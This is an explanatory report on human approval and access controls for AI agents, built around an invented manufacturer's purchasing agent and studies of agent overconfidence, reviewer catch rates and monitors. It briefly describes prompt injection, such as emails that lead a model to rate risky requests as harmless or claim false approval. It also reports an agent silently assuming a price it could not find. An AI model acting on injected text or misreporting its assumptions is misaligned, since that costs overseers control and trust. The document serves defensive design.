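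A narrow purchasing grant might let the agent order one listed bracket from one supplier, at up to $8.20 each and up to 600 a month, until December. A general permission to order from that supplier would be far too broad. IMDA gives no figures on how often CodeBuddy's users approve requests or what problems they catch, so the case is useful as a design example but doesn't show how well the approvals work.

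### Four kinds of threshold

Tencent's defaults are fixed categories. A company can also use money limits, the agent's own confidence, or an estimate of the expected loss.

| Threshold | Good for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed category, such as "every change to bank details waits" | Severe or unusual actions; easy to explain and audit | Can put trivial and serious cases together |
| Money limit, such as "orders above $4,000 wait" | Orders and payments | Misses harm unrelated to price, and many small orders |
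| Confidence score, such as "wait if the agent is less than 90 percent sure" | Finding extra cases to review | The agent may be confident and wrong |
| Expected loss, the average cost of mistakes on similar actions | Choosing the money limit; comparing review with other safeguards | Needs numbers the company may not have |

An advantage of categories and money limits is that ordinary software can apply them. AWS advises against letting a language model decide how risky a request is if the model has read the same untrusted content as the agent, because a malicious email could cause it to rate the request as harmless. AWS accepts a model's assessment as an extra input, provided that fixed rules determine the final decision. Those rules can also depend on the time of day, how often requests are made and recent anomalies.

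### How far to trust an agent's confidence

A confidence score can direct reviewers to an agent's mistakes only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. Recent studies of this have had mixed to poor results.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult coding tasks. A second agent running on the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it worked. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models from six companies on 41 questions about invented financial documents. Each model answered every question three times and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for the three coding models and two of Sánchez's models. For Sánchez's models, it counts only answers with a confidence rating of 90 or above, given when the relevant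 documents were mixed with irrelevant ones.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Share correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 81% | Sánchez |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 89% | Sánchez |

The newer models look better, but the tasks were also much easier for them, so the table doesn't show a trend. Sánchez worked alone, and his grading software marked some correct answers as wrong because they used a different wording or date format, so the true gaps are probably smaller. Across all the models, 72 percent of wrong answers on the mixed documents had a confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about half.

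A company can correct for overconfidence by recording how often answers with a given score turned out to be right. If answers the agent scored at 98 were right 81 percent of the time, a reviewer can treat a score of 98 as an 81 percent chance of being right. This correction doesn't identify which answers are wrong. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above, including the 17 percent that were marked wrong. In the coding study, the reviewing agent scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure only 51 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

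Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, rather than to judge whether the solution was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered the scores of good and bad solutions almost equally, which didn't help to separate them. The improvement for the other two models could have been due to chance.

The timing of an agent's confidence score also matters. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of long tasks, agents were on average 77 percent confident halfway through but succeeded 31 percent of the time. They were still overconfident at the end. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools such as web search tend to make agents overconfident, so an agent that compares suppliers online may be too sure of its choice.

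Training may help agents predict their own failures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), rewarding a model for confidence that matched its real results produced a useful early warning in simple text-based environments. The model got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a task would fail. The manufacturer's agent might similarly learn that orders for custom parts often go wrong, but not which of this week's custom orders is wrong.

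An agent can also change what it does without much change in its stated confidence. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) found in experiments that fabricated evidence about unanswerable questions shifted the stated probability by 3 percentage points and the rate of deciding to act by 48. A misleading quotation could similarly affect an order, although buying brackets is a more answerable problem.

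The manufacturer can reasonably use a low confidence score as a reason to send a $900 order to a buyer who would otherwise not have seen it, but it shouldn't use a high score to release an order that another rule holds.

### The expected-loss rule

Money limits need a basis, and the usual one is habit. An expected-loss calculation gives a better starting point. It needs four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the action is wrong
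- *L*, the loss if it is wrong and nobody stops it
- *d*, the chance that the approver catches the error
- *c*, the cost of the review, including any delay.

Without a review, the company loses p × L on average. With a review, it always pays c, and it still suffers the loss whenever the approver misses an error, which costs p × (1 − d) × L on average. The review is worth its cost when

c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

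Subtracting p × (1 − d) × L from both sides gives the rule: ask a person when

**p × L × d > c**

Suppose that 1 percent of the purchasing agent's orders are wrong, a buyer catches 60 percent of the wrong ones, and a twelve-minute review costs $12 at $60 an hour. The rule then gives L > $12 / (0.01 × 0.6) = $2,000. The company can return or use some of what it orders by mistake. If it loses half the value of a wrong order on average, a $2,000 loss corresponds to a $4,000 order.

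If 40 of the 400 weekly orders exceed $4,000 and average $7,000, reviewing them costs $480 and prevents an average loss of $840 a week. If the buyers have time for only 20 reviews, they should choose the 20 orders with the largest expected saving. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows this in a more general version of the calculation, which also counts the harm from wrong rejections. If buyers rejected 1 percent of good orders and each rejection cost $100, the cost of a review would rise from $12 to about $13.

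The same rule supports checking every change of bank details. Suppose only one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, each fraud would take $60,000 before the real supplier complained, and a phone call catches 90 percent of frauds. Each call then prevents an average loss of $54, well above what it costs.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler rule for an agent with a perfect reviewer. The agent should ask for approval whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the loss from a wrong action. For a $12 review and a $2,000 loss, the threshold is 99.4 percent. A confidence score would have to be precise enough to apply that threshold before it could replace the money limit. A model with 98 percent confidence and 81 percent accuracy is nowhere near precise enough.

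Telling an agent how bad a mistake is compared with asking for help, then letting it decide, isn't reliable either. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models choices based on real decisions, such as loan approvals, along with a hint and the hint's accuracy. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would ask for help half the time. It ranged from 53 percent to above 100 percent, so some models mostly asked even when the hint was almost certainly right. When they told GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as asking and gave it more time to reason, it made the right choice in 87 percent of cases, up from 65 percent. A smaller Qwen model reached 79 percent. After training on worked examples, the Qwen model made the right choice almost every time, but only when the prompt included the accuracy figure. These are older and mostly small models, so current ones may do better.

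### When approvers catch fewer errors

If the chance that a buyer catches an error falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the rule's threshold triples to a $6,000 loss, or a $12,000 order. A company that followed the rule literally would respond to careless reviews by letting the agent place orders three times as large without approval.

A $10,000 order shows why that conclusion is wrong. If there is a 1 percent chance of an error that would lose half the order's value, leaving the order unreviewed costs $50 on average. A good review lowers the total to $32, with $12 for the review and $20 for the errors it misses. With a poor review, the total is $52. Dropping the poor review therefore saves $2, but the company still pays $18 more than it would with a good one.

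This table shows that a worse approver and a more accurate agent both raise the threshold but have different effects on the average loss from an unreviewed order at that threshold.

| | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Order threshold | Average loss from an unreviewed order at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 0.6 | $4,000 | $20 |
| Worse approver | 1% | 0.2 | $12,000 | $60 |
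| More accurate agent | 0.5% | 0.6 | $8,000 | $20 |

The higher limit is justified for the more accurate agent, because the company risks no more on each order than before. When approvers get worse at reviewing orders, the company should keep the old limit while it improves the reviews or adds another safeguard. It could have ordinary software compare each price with the contract, which lowers the chance of error, or agree a 24-hour cancellation period with suppliers, which lowers the loss from an error. If neither is possible, a buyer should place the larger orders personally.

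The catch rate may also depend on how many orders the company sends for review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a set number of cases. With that number at 25, 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw all 125 test actions, and 42 percent got through when the reviewer saw a selected 64 percent of them. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence about real people, whose catch rates the next section covers. But it shows why a company can't lower the threshold to $500 and assume that buyers will still catch 60 percent of errors.

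### Where the rule fails

The threshold depends heavily on the agent's error rate, which nobody knows for a new agent. With the other numbers unchanged, an error rate of 0.3 percent gives an order threshold of about $13,300, and a rate of 3 percent gives about $1,300. A company should start with a pessimistic estimate and revise it as runs accumulate. It can also use different error rates for different kinds of order. If 5 percent of first orders from new suppliers go wrong, the threshold for those is $800, low enough that the manufacturer might as well review them all.

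Fraud makes the error rate even less stable. If criminals discover that nobody checks orders or invoices below $4,000, they will keep their fraudulent ones under that amount, and last year's error rate will underestimate this year's.

Rare, very large losses are another problem for the rule. Suppose one order in 100,000 contains a mistake that costs $1 million. A review that catches 60 percent of such mistakes prevents an average loss of $6 per order, so a company following the rule would skip the $12 review. That might suit a very large company, but the average is a poor guide for a mid-sized manufacturer that couldn't survive the loss. The manufacturer also couldn't check the estimate, because its agent would take almost five years to place 100,000 orders. The company should decide how much it can afford to lose at once, then forbid or hold for approval any action that could plausibly lose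 more, however unlikely the loss seems.

The rule also treats each error as a separate event. The oversized fastener orders from the earlier example, at $4,500 each, would now wait for approval. But the same misreading could turn $360 orders into $3,600 orders, which would go through without approval. Thirty such errors in 3,000 orders is still an error rate of 1 percent, so the average could be correct even if all the errors happened in one week.

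Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that errors within an agent's run were linked and showed that accurate confidence at each step doesn't ensure accurate confidence in the whole run. If a purchase takes five steps and each is right 99 percent of the time, the whole purchase could be right from 95 to 99 percent of the time, depending on how often the errors occur together.

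A second model from another company is only a partial remedy. In Sánchez's study, models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions. At least four of the six models failed together on 47 percent of the questions that any of them got wrong, or 14 percent under the provisional regrading. The size of the overlap is uncertain, but the manufacturer shouldn't count a second model as an independent approver.

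### Limits on running totals

Suppose the agent places ten orders of $3,900 with one supplier in a week. Reviewing each order would cost $12 and prevent an average loss of $11.70, so all ten go through without review. Together they commit the company to spending $39,000 that no person has approved. A human buyer would need a manager's approval for a single $39,000 order.

Letting the ten orders pass could be reasonable if they were unrelated, but orders to the same supplier in the same week often share a cause, such as a misread quotation or a fraudulent supplier. A buyer who reviews all ten together might spot that cause. If that review still cost about $12 and caught errors as reliably as before, it would prevent an average loss of $117.

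The manufacturer therefore needs a limit on the running total as well as on each order. It might allow $10,000 of unreviewed orders per supplier in any seven days. A third $3,900 order would bring the total to $11,700, so it would wait for approval, with $7,800 already committed. The same limit would stop the third of the oversized fastener orders if they all went to one supplier. A second limit on all suppliers together would guard against errors spread among them. If orders normally total $240,000 a week, the company might set that limit at $300,000.

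How the software counts matters as much as the amounts:

- It should use a rolling seven days, since a calendar week lets the agent spend up to the limit on Sunday night and again on Monday morning.
- It should add up the orders of every agent that can buy from the supplier.
- It should count an order when the agent submits it, even if the connection times out, and remove it only when the supplier confirms a cancellation.
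- It should group supplier records that share a bank account, because one business can appear under two names.

When an order reaches the limit, the buyer should see the whole series of orders, because another $3,900 order from a familiar supplier looks routine by itself. Approving that order shouldn't automatically release the next seven.

IMDA describes a similar limit at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company that uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises a maximum for the combined bank transfer, set at the total of base salaries plus a margin. The system blocks anything beyond that limit. Payroll suits this approach because the company knows roughly what the total should be. Purchasing varies more, so the manufacturer would need a wider margin, perhaps based on the production plan, to avoid stopping normal orders in a busy week.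 A limit on the total also doesn't control who receives the money, so a payroll run could stay below its maximum and still send one employee's salary to the wrong account.

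## Whether human approvers catch errors

A company should check the expected-loss rule's assumption that a buyer catches 60 percent of the wrong orders she reviews. In studies from 2026, people supervising AI agents caught from about one error in eight to three in four. The share they catch seems to depend heavily on what information the request includes, how many requests they have already answered and how well they know the work.

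### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Approvers are prone to automation bias, which is trusting a machine's output too readily, and to approval fatigue, which comes from repetition. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve after a lot of clicking. A buyer can have automation bias without being fatigued. On Monday morning she may accept the agent's price because it is usually right, and by the fortieth request she may not read the price at all.

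Both problems are older than AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces them to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need when the automation fails. Later researchers found that people monitor a machine less when it is reliable, and understand less of what it is doing when they are "out of the loop". A legal commentary on Mondaq calls automation bias a predictable response to real reliability, because doubting any one output feels irrational when a system is right 99.7 percent of the time.

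People also miss errors in other people's work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which reviewers of scientific manuscripts found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted. Training helped little. This suggests that a company can't count on its buyers to catch nearly every error.

### What people caught when they supervised agents

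The largest test comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They rejected the command 13.6 percent of the time, while the automated check that Anthropic was about to make its default blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

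The testers had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. Someone protecting her own employer's database would probably be more careful, though this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The catch rate also fell during sessions, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, though some of it may reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

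Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks supplied with the task. Participants had been warned that those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

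In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but their extra checks were often the wrong ones. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, a buyer could carefully add up an order without reading the contract. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't recognise it.

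Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

Seeing an agent fail may help people catch its later errors, but the effect may not last. In the Dissanayake study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence at best.

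*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without a software background on everyday actions such as payments and emails, rather than programming tasks. Each person supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on an automated review, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

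The standing rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action. With standing rules, 148 of the 245 unrequested actions went ahead, about 60 percent, which implies that people asked to approve each action let through about 40 percent. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved 133 of the 148 actions that went ahead.

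### What an acceptance rate shows

Developers' usage data seem to show the same pattern. Anthropic reports that users accept 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, up from 93 percent in earlier company data quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. Many users avoid the requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105, including 80 in which the user had switched on automatic approval.

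But a high acceptance rate doesn't prove careless review. The override rate, the share of requests that approvers reject or change, depends on the share of requests that are wrong (*p*), the share of those that the approver catches (*d*), and the share of good requests that the approver rejects (*f*).

override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

A company can't tell from the override rate alone how well its approvers catch errors. If 3 percent of requests are wrong, a perfect approver would override 3 percent. An approver who catches only 15 percent of the wrong requests and never rejects a good one would also override 3 percent if 20 percent of requests were wrong.

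According to Anthropic, users reject 3 percent of permission requests and 39 percent of plans, which it takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. They may well do so, but people also reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, whereas few people have a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence of careless approval than the 97 percent approval rate for permission requests.

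*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, so a high acceptance rate isn't evidence of trust.

### How many orders a buyer can review

If a proper review of one order at the invented manufacturer takes 12 minutes, reviewing all 400 weekly orders would take 80 hours, or two full-time jobs. If the approval thresholds hold 60 orders a week for review, 40 because of their value and 20 for other reasons such as a new supplier, the reviews would take 12 hours.

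One buyer who sets aside 15 hours a week for this is busy for 80 percent of that time. She needs the slack because requests arrive in bunches. If they arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before she starts on one, where *u* is the share of her reviewing time already taken:

wait = review time × u / (1 − u)

When the reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time, an order waits 48 minutes of reviewing time. If volume grows by a fifth, to 72 orders, she is busy 96 percent of the time and the wait rises to 4.8 hours. At three hours of reviewing a day, that wait lasts more than a day and a half.

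If volume doubles to 120 orders a week, reviewing them takes 24 hours and she has 15, so the backlog grows by 45 orders every week. After four weeks, 180 orders are waiting, and a new one would take more than two weeks to reach her.

The planners would complain long before then, and she would speed up. To clear 120 orders in 15 hours, she would have to average seven and a half minutes on each. If the faster pace cut her catch rate from 60 to 30 percent, and 1 percent of the orders were wrong, she would still catch about one error every three weeks, but she would miss almost one a week instead of about one a month.

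Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they spotted the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time probably went on fixing the defect.

Two buyers with 15 hours each, sharing one queue, could review all 120 orders with an average wait of about 21 minutes, less than half the average wait when one buyer reviewed 60 orders.

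The choice of agent also affects the review workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one system needed human review of 39.2 percent of its cases, and the other needed it for 29.6 percent. For the manufacturer, with 400 orders a week, that difference would add nearly eight hours of reviewing each week.

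### What a request should show

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the approval request affects whether people catch errors. Each of their 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file that has an ordinary name but that the agent earlier filled with raw invoice rows. The recipient and the tool are allowed, and only the file's history shows the problem.

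| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

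Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. The last step may also have helped, but the uncertainty range includes no effect. Rejections of legitimate requests also rose slightly. In real work, far fewer than half the requests would be unsafe, which makes it harder to stay alert.

A request to approve a purchase needs to state the exact action, the amount, the recipient, what has changed, the evidence and the alternatives. Suppose the purchasing agent wants to buy brackets at $9.50 when the contract price is $8. Its request might read as follows.

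| Part of the request | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|
| Warning from the purchasing system | Price is 19 percent above the signed contract |
| Exact action | Create an order for 500 steel brackets at $9.50 each |
| Amount | $4,750, which brings this supplier's seven-day total to $9,150 |
| Recipient | The supplier's name and order address, with no change to its record since March |
| What changed | The last order was for 500 at $8.00 |
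| Evidence | Links to the quotation, the contract and the planner's request |
| Agent's assumption | The new quotation replaces the contract price |
| Alternatives | Hold the supplier to the contract, or buy from a second supplier at $8.30 with delivery in nine days; stock lasts twelve |
| Undoing it | Free to cancel until the supplier accepts, usually within a day |

The facts shown to an approver should come from the company's own systems, because an agent that has misread a quotation will also describe it wrongly. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs agents, recommends putting the system's warning above the agent's words, since a model can give a calm reason for a dangerous command. It also recommends that a notification on a locked phone let the user reject a request but not approve it.

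According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical approval request in products on the market is a raw command on a single line, which technical users can judge but most others can't. Tencent's CodeBuddy adds a plain-language explanation to complex commands. In an example from IMDA, it explains that a command will back up a database to a named location without changing the original.

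IMDA also suggests including a confidence score. But agents are overconfident, so a score of "98 percent" would probably give the buyer more reassurance than useful information.

The row for assumptions comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants asked the agent whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it, and only three participants noticed. In the second study, people recognised 65 percent of wrong answers when the display listed requirements and assumptions, compared with 39 percent when it showed a flowchart of the agent's steps. The tasks differed between displays, so the gap only suggests that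 the list helped.

In the third study, an improved display helped participants find errors faster but hardly changed their accuracy, which was 77 percent with the new display and 73 percent with the old one. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. A company that redesigns its request form should therefore test whether the new form helps buyers catch more errors, since buyers may like it and feel more confident even if it doesn't.

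### Actions, plans, samples and live supervision

Approving each action is only one way to involve a person.

| Form of review | Can it stop a mistake? | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Yes | A few costly actions | Fatigue, and earlier steps are out of sight |
| Approve a plan | Yes, before work starts | Long tasks with predictable steps | The agent can carry out a good plan badly |
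| Review a sample afterwards | No, but it can stop repeats | Frequent actions that the company can reverse | Seldom finds a single error |
| Supervise live | Only if the person is quick enough | First trials and short, unusual runs | Few people can keep watching closely |

Approving a plan reduces the number of approval requests and lets the buyer correct a misunderstanding before it affects twenty orders. But a plan can also make errors harder to suspect. In design studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Similarly, a buyer who approves a sensible plan, such as "Get three quotations and choose the cheapest", may not suspect that the agent then misread one of the prices.

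There is little evidence that live supervision is the safest option. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked alongside a team of agents and detected 12, 12 and 26 percent of the specialist agents' recorded errors. Other agents caught many of the rest, so the person may not have needed to. Live supervision also takes up much of the time an agent is supposed to save. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants wanted to leave the agent running and do other work.

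Random sampling takes little time and is good at finding errors that share a cause. If 340 of the manufacturer's orders go out unreviewed each week, a finance clerk could check a random 20 in four hours. A single wrong order has about a 6 percent chance of being in the sample, but if the agent misread the same delivery term on 30 orders, the chance that at least one is sampled is about 85 percent. The commentary on Mondaq recommends drawing such samples outside the normal review queue, so that reviewers can't predict which outputs will get a closer look.

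Sampling is also useful alongside automated flags, because it reaches cases the software didn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the main US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60 percent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their error target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by adding ordinary review of unflagged cases. The detection rates were assumptions, but the same reasoning would apply to orders.

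### Who should approve

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is plausible. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The manufacturer should therefore have someone who knows machine parts review an order for them, even if a colleague in IT knows the agent better.

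The approver also needs to be free to refuse. According to the Mondaq commentary, people who won't click "approve" until they understand something tend to strike colleagues as a source of friction. If a planner complains to the buyer's manager whenever an order waits, the buyer will learn to stop asking questions. The company could help by giving her protected reviewing time and not judging her by how many orders she clears.

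The approval form can also push people towards approving if only rejections require a written reason, because approving is then less work. IMDA suggests that companies require a written reason for high-risk decisions, whether the person approves or rejects.

The buyer also has to make clear what she is rejecting. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If she rejects the $9.50 price, the agent might reasonably try another supplier. But if the factory is about to stop using that bracket, she needs a way to refuse the purchase altogether.

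The approver will sometimes be away. Four of the five systems tested in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* wait indefinitely for an answer to an approval request. The manufacturer should name a deputy and set a deadline after which unanswered requests expire, so that nobody accidentally approves a month-old price.

### Measuring the review

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing. IMDA recommends tracking the override rate and the response time. Companies can also measure the share of planted errors that approvers catch.

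An override rate is most useful for deciding what to investigate. If one buyer rejects 10 percent of requests and her colleagues reject 2 percent, she may be more careful, or she may handle all the new suppliers.

Response times can mislead in both directions. A two-second approval of a $7,000 order is a bad sign. But in the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw a stated consequence decided about five seconds faster than those who read the full log, and they approved fewer unsafe requests. A long response may only mean that the buyer was away. Counting clicks and keystrokes can mislead too. In the Dissanayake study, people who fixed a silent defect spent 62 percent of the time not typing, presumably because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it.

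A company can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. It puts an order it knows is wrong into the queue and makes sure that approving it sends nothing to a supplier. If buyers catch 12 of 20 such orders, the estimated catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 39 to 78 percent. At one test a week, getting this rough estimate takes 20 weeks.

Which errors the tests use matters even more than how many. Participants in the Dissanayake study fixed between 8 and 75 percent of the silent defects, depending on the task, so a company's choice of tests could largely determine its score. The fairest tests use mistakes the agent has actually made. Buyers should know that tests exist, and a single miss shouldn't lead to discipline, or they will focus on spotting the tests. The tests also have to look like ordinary orders, because a buyer who learns that they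 always involve an unfamiliar supplier can score well without catching other errors.

When approvers rarely override the agent, a high score on planted errors suggests that the agent is accurate, while a low score suggests that approvers are rubber-stamping. Using both measures, the company can also estimate how often the agent is wrong. If buyers correctly reject 1.2 percent of held orders and catch 60 percent of planted errors, about 2 percent of held orders are wrong (1.2 / 0.6), provided that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

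### Whether approval is mostly ceremony

Some writers think approval of this kind is largely for show. The Mondaq commentary describes approvers as decorative if they lack time, context or expertise. An executive at the networking company Extreme Networks argues in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that people should judge an agent's outcomes and whether it stayed within its limits, instead of reviewing every action. He works for a vendor, but Anthropic's experiment supports him. Its automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. Adding those six to the commands the check blocked would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

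This result strongly supports putting an automated check first, but it is weaker evidence for removing people, because software can recognise a clearly dangerous command from the text alone. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the check blocked in the experiment, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Hossain and colleagues also tested an automated monitor that tracked where each file's contents came from. For one agent, across 120 runs with malicious content, blocking whatever the monitor flagged or couldn't assess cut runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6. Completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 of 120. In a separate test, the monitor caught 86 percent of violations that built up over several steps, but only 64 percent when part of the record was missing. A purchasing check would have similar gaps. Its data might not show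 that a supplier's factory flooded yesterday, while the buyer who spoke to the supplier would know.

A reviewer also has to consult the source records. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI-written drafts about companies' financial statements. It caught none of the planted errors without consulting the statements, 32 percent with one lookup and all of them with nine. At the manufacturer, a model that reads only the order, without the contract and past prices, would add little.

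The other common answer is to send people fewer requests, and the evidence for it is mixed. In Yan's study, standing rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but more overreach got through. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approvers who tire, and concluded that fewer requests help only if the important ones remain. When the simulated system asked approvers only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31 percent of sessions, mostly through actions that no longer needed approval. The simulation assumed the fatigue, but its conclusion makes sense. If the manufacturer stops asking buyers about small orders, price checks and running totals have to cover those orders instead.

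So the manufacturer could use ordinary software to compare every order with the contract, have buyers review the 60 that need judgment, and plant a wrong order among them each week. If the buyers still catch only one planted error in seven, the manufacturer should set the agent's limits as though nobody reviewed the orders.

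## Enforcing access limits and approvals outside the model

A limit on the purchasing agent holds only if the company enforces it in ordinary software that the agent can't change or bypass.

### Why an instruction is not an access control

An instruction such as "never order above $5,000" makes a large order less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the rest of the model's input also affects its output. An access control can block the order regardless of what the model generates.

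*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a design paper on agents that manage computer infrastructure, argues that "the model is not a security boundary". Its design assumes that an attacker already controls which tools the agent calls and what it asks them to do, so it relies only on controls that would still work in that case. The manufacturer can make the same assumption by ignoring the agent's instructions and listing everything the agent's accounts could do in an hour, which currently includes placing a $40,000 order.

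Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that an agent may use in a decision from the authority to make it. The agent can learn from a supplier's email that steel prices have risen. If the supplier also writes that the finance director has approved the new price, that is only a claim, and reading it should not give the agent any permission. The approval has to come from the company's own records.

Instructions are still useful because they reduce the number of requests that other controls have to stop. Suppose the agent follows a rule in 99 percent of its 400 weekly orders. Software should still block the other four, and blocking so few won't disrupt purchasing.

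### One tool call through a gateway

A gateway is software that sits between the agent and the company's systems. It holds the credentials for those systems, so the agent has to go through it for every action. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the vendor SuperAgentX, describes each request by its principal (who is asking), action, resource and context. These four terms come from Cedar, an existing language for writing access rules. For an order of brackets, the principal is the purchasing agent acting for the head of purchasing, the action is creating an order, and the resource is the supplier's account. The context includes the quantity, the price and what the agent has already ordered that week.

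The order then goes through these steps:

1. The agent submits the order with a credential that identifies it and no other program.
2. The gateway confirms that the agent is in the inventory and that its authority to buy hasn't expired.
3. The gateway looks up the supplier's status, the contract price and the supplier's seven-day total in the company's own records.
4. It compares the request with the company's rules and allows, holds or denies it.
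5. If it allows the order, it places it with its own credentials and gives the agent the order number.
6. The purchasing system checks the order against its own limits for agents before accepting it.

With the thresholds the manufacturer has already chosen, three similar requests get different results.

| Request (invented) | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 500 brackets at $8 | Allow and notify a buyer | The price matches the contract, and $4,000 is the most the agent can order without approval |
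| 500 brackets at $9.50 | Hold for a buyer | The price is 19 percent above the contract |
| 500 brackets at $8 from a supplier the quality department has suspended | Deny | Only the quality department can lift the suspension |

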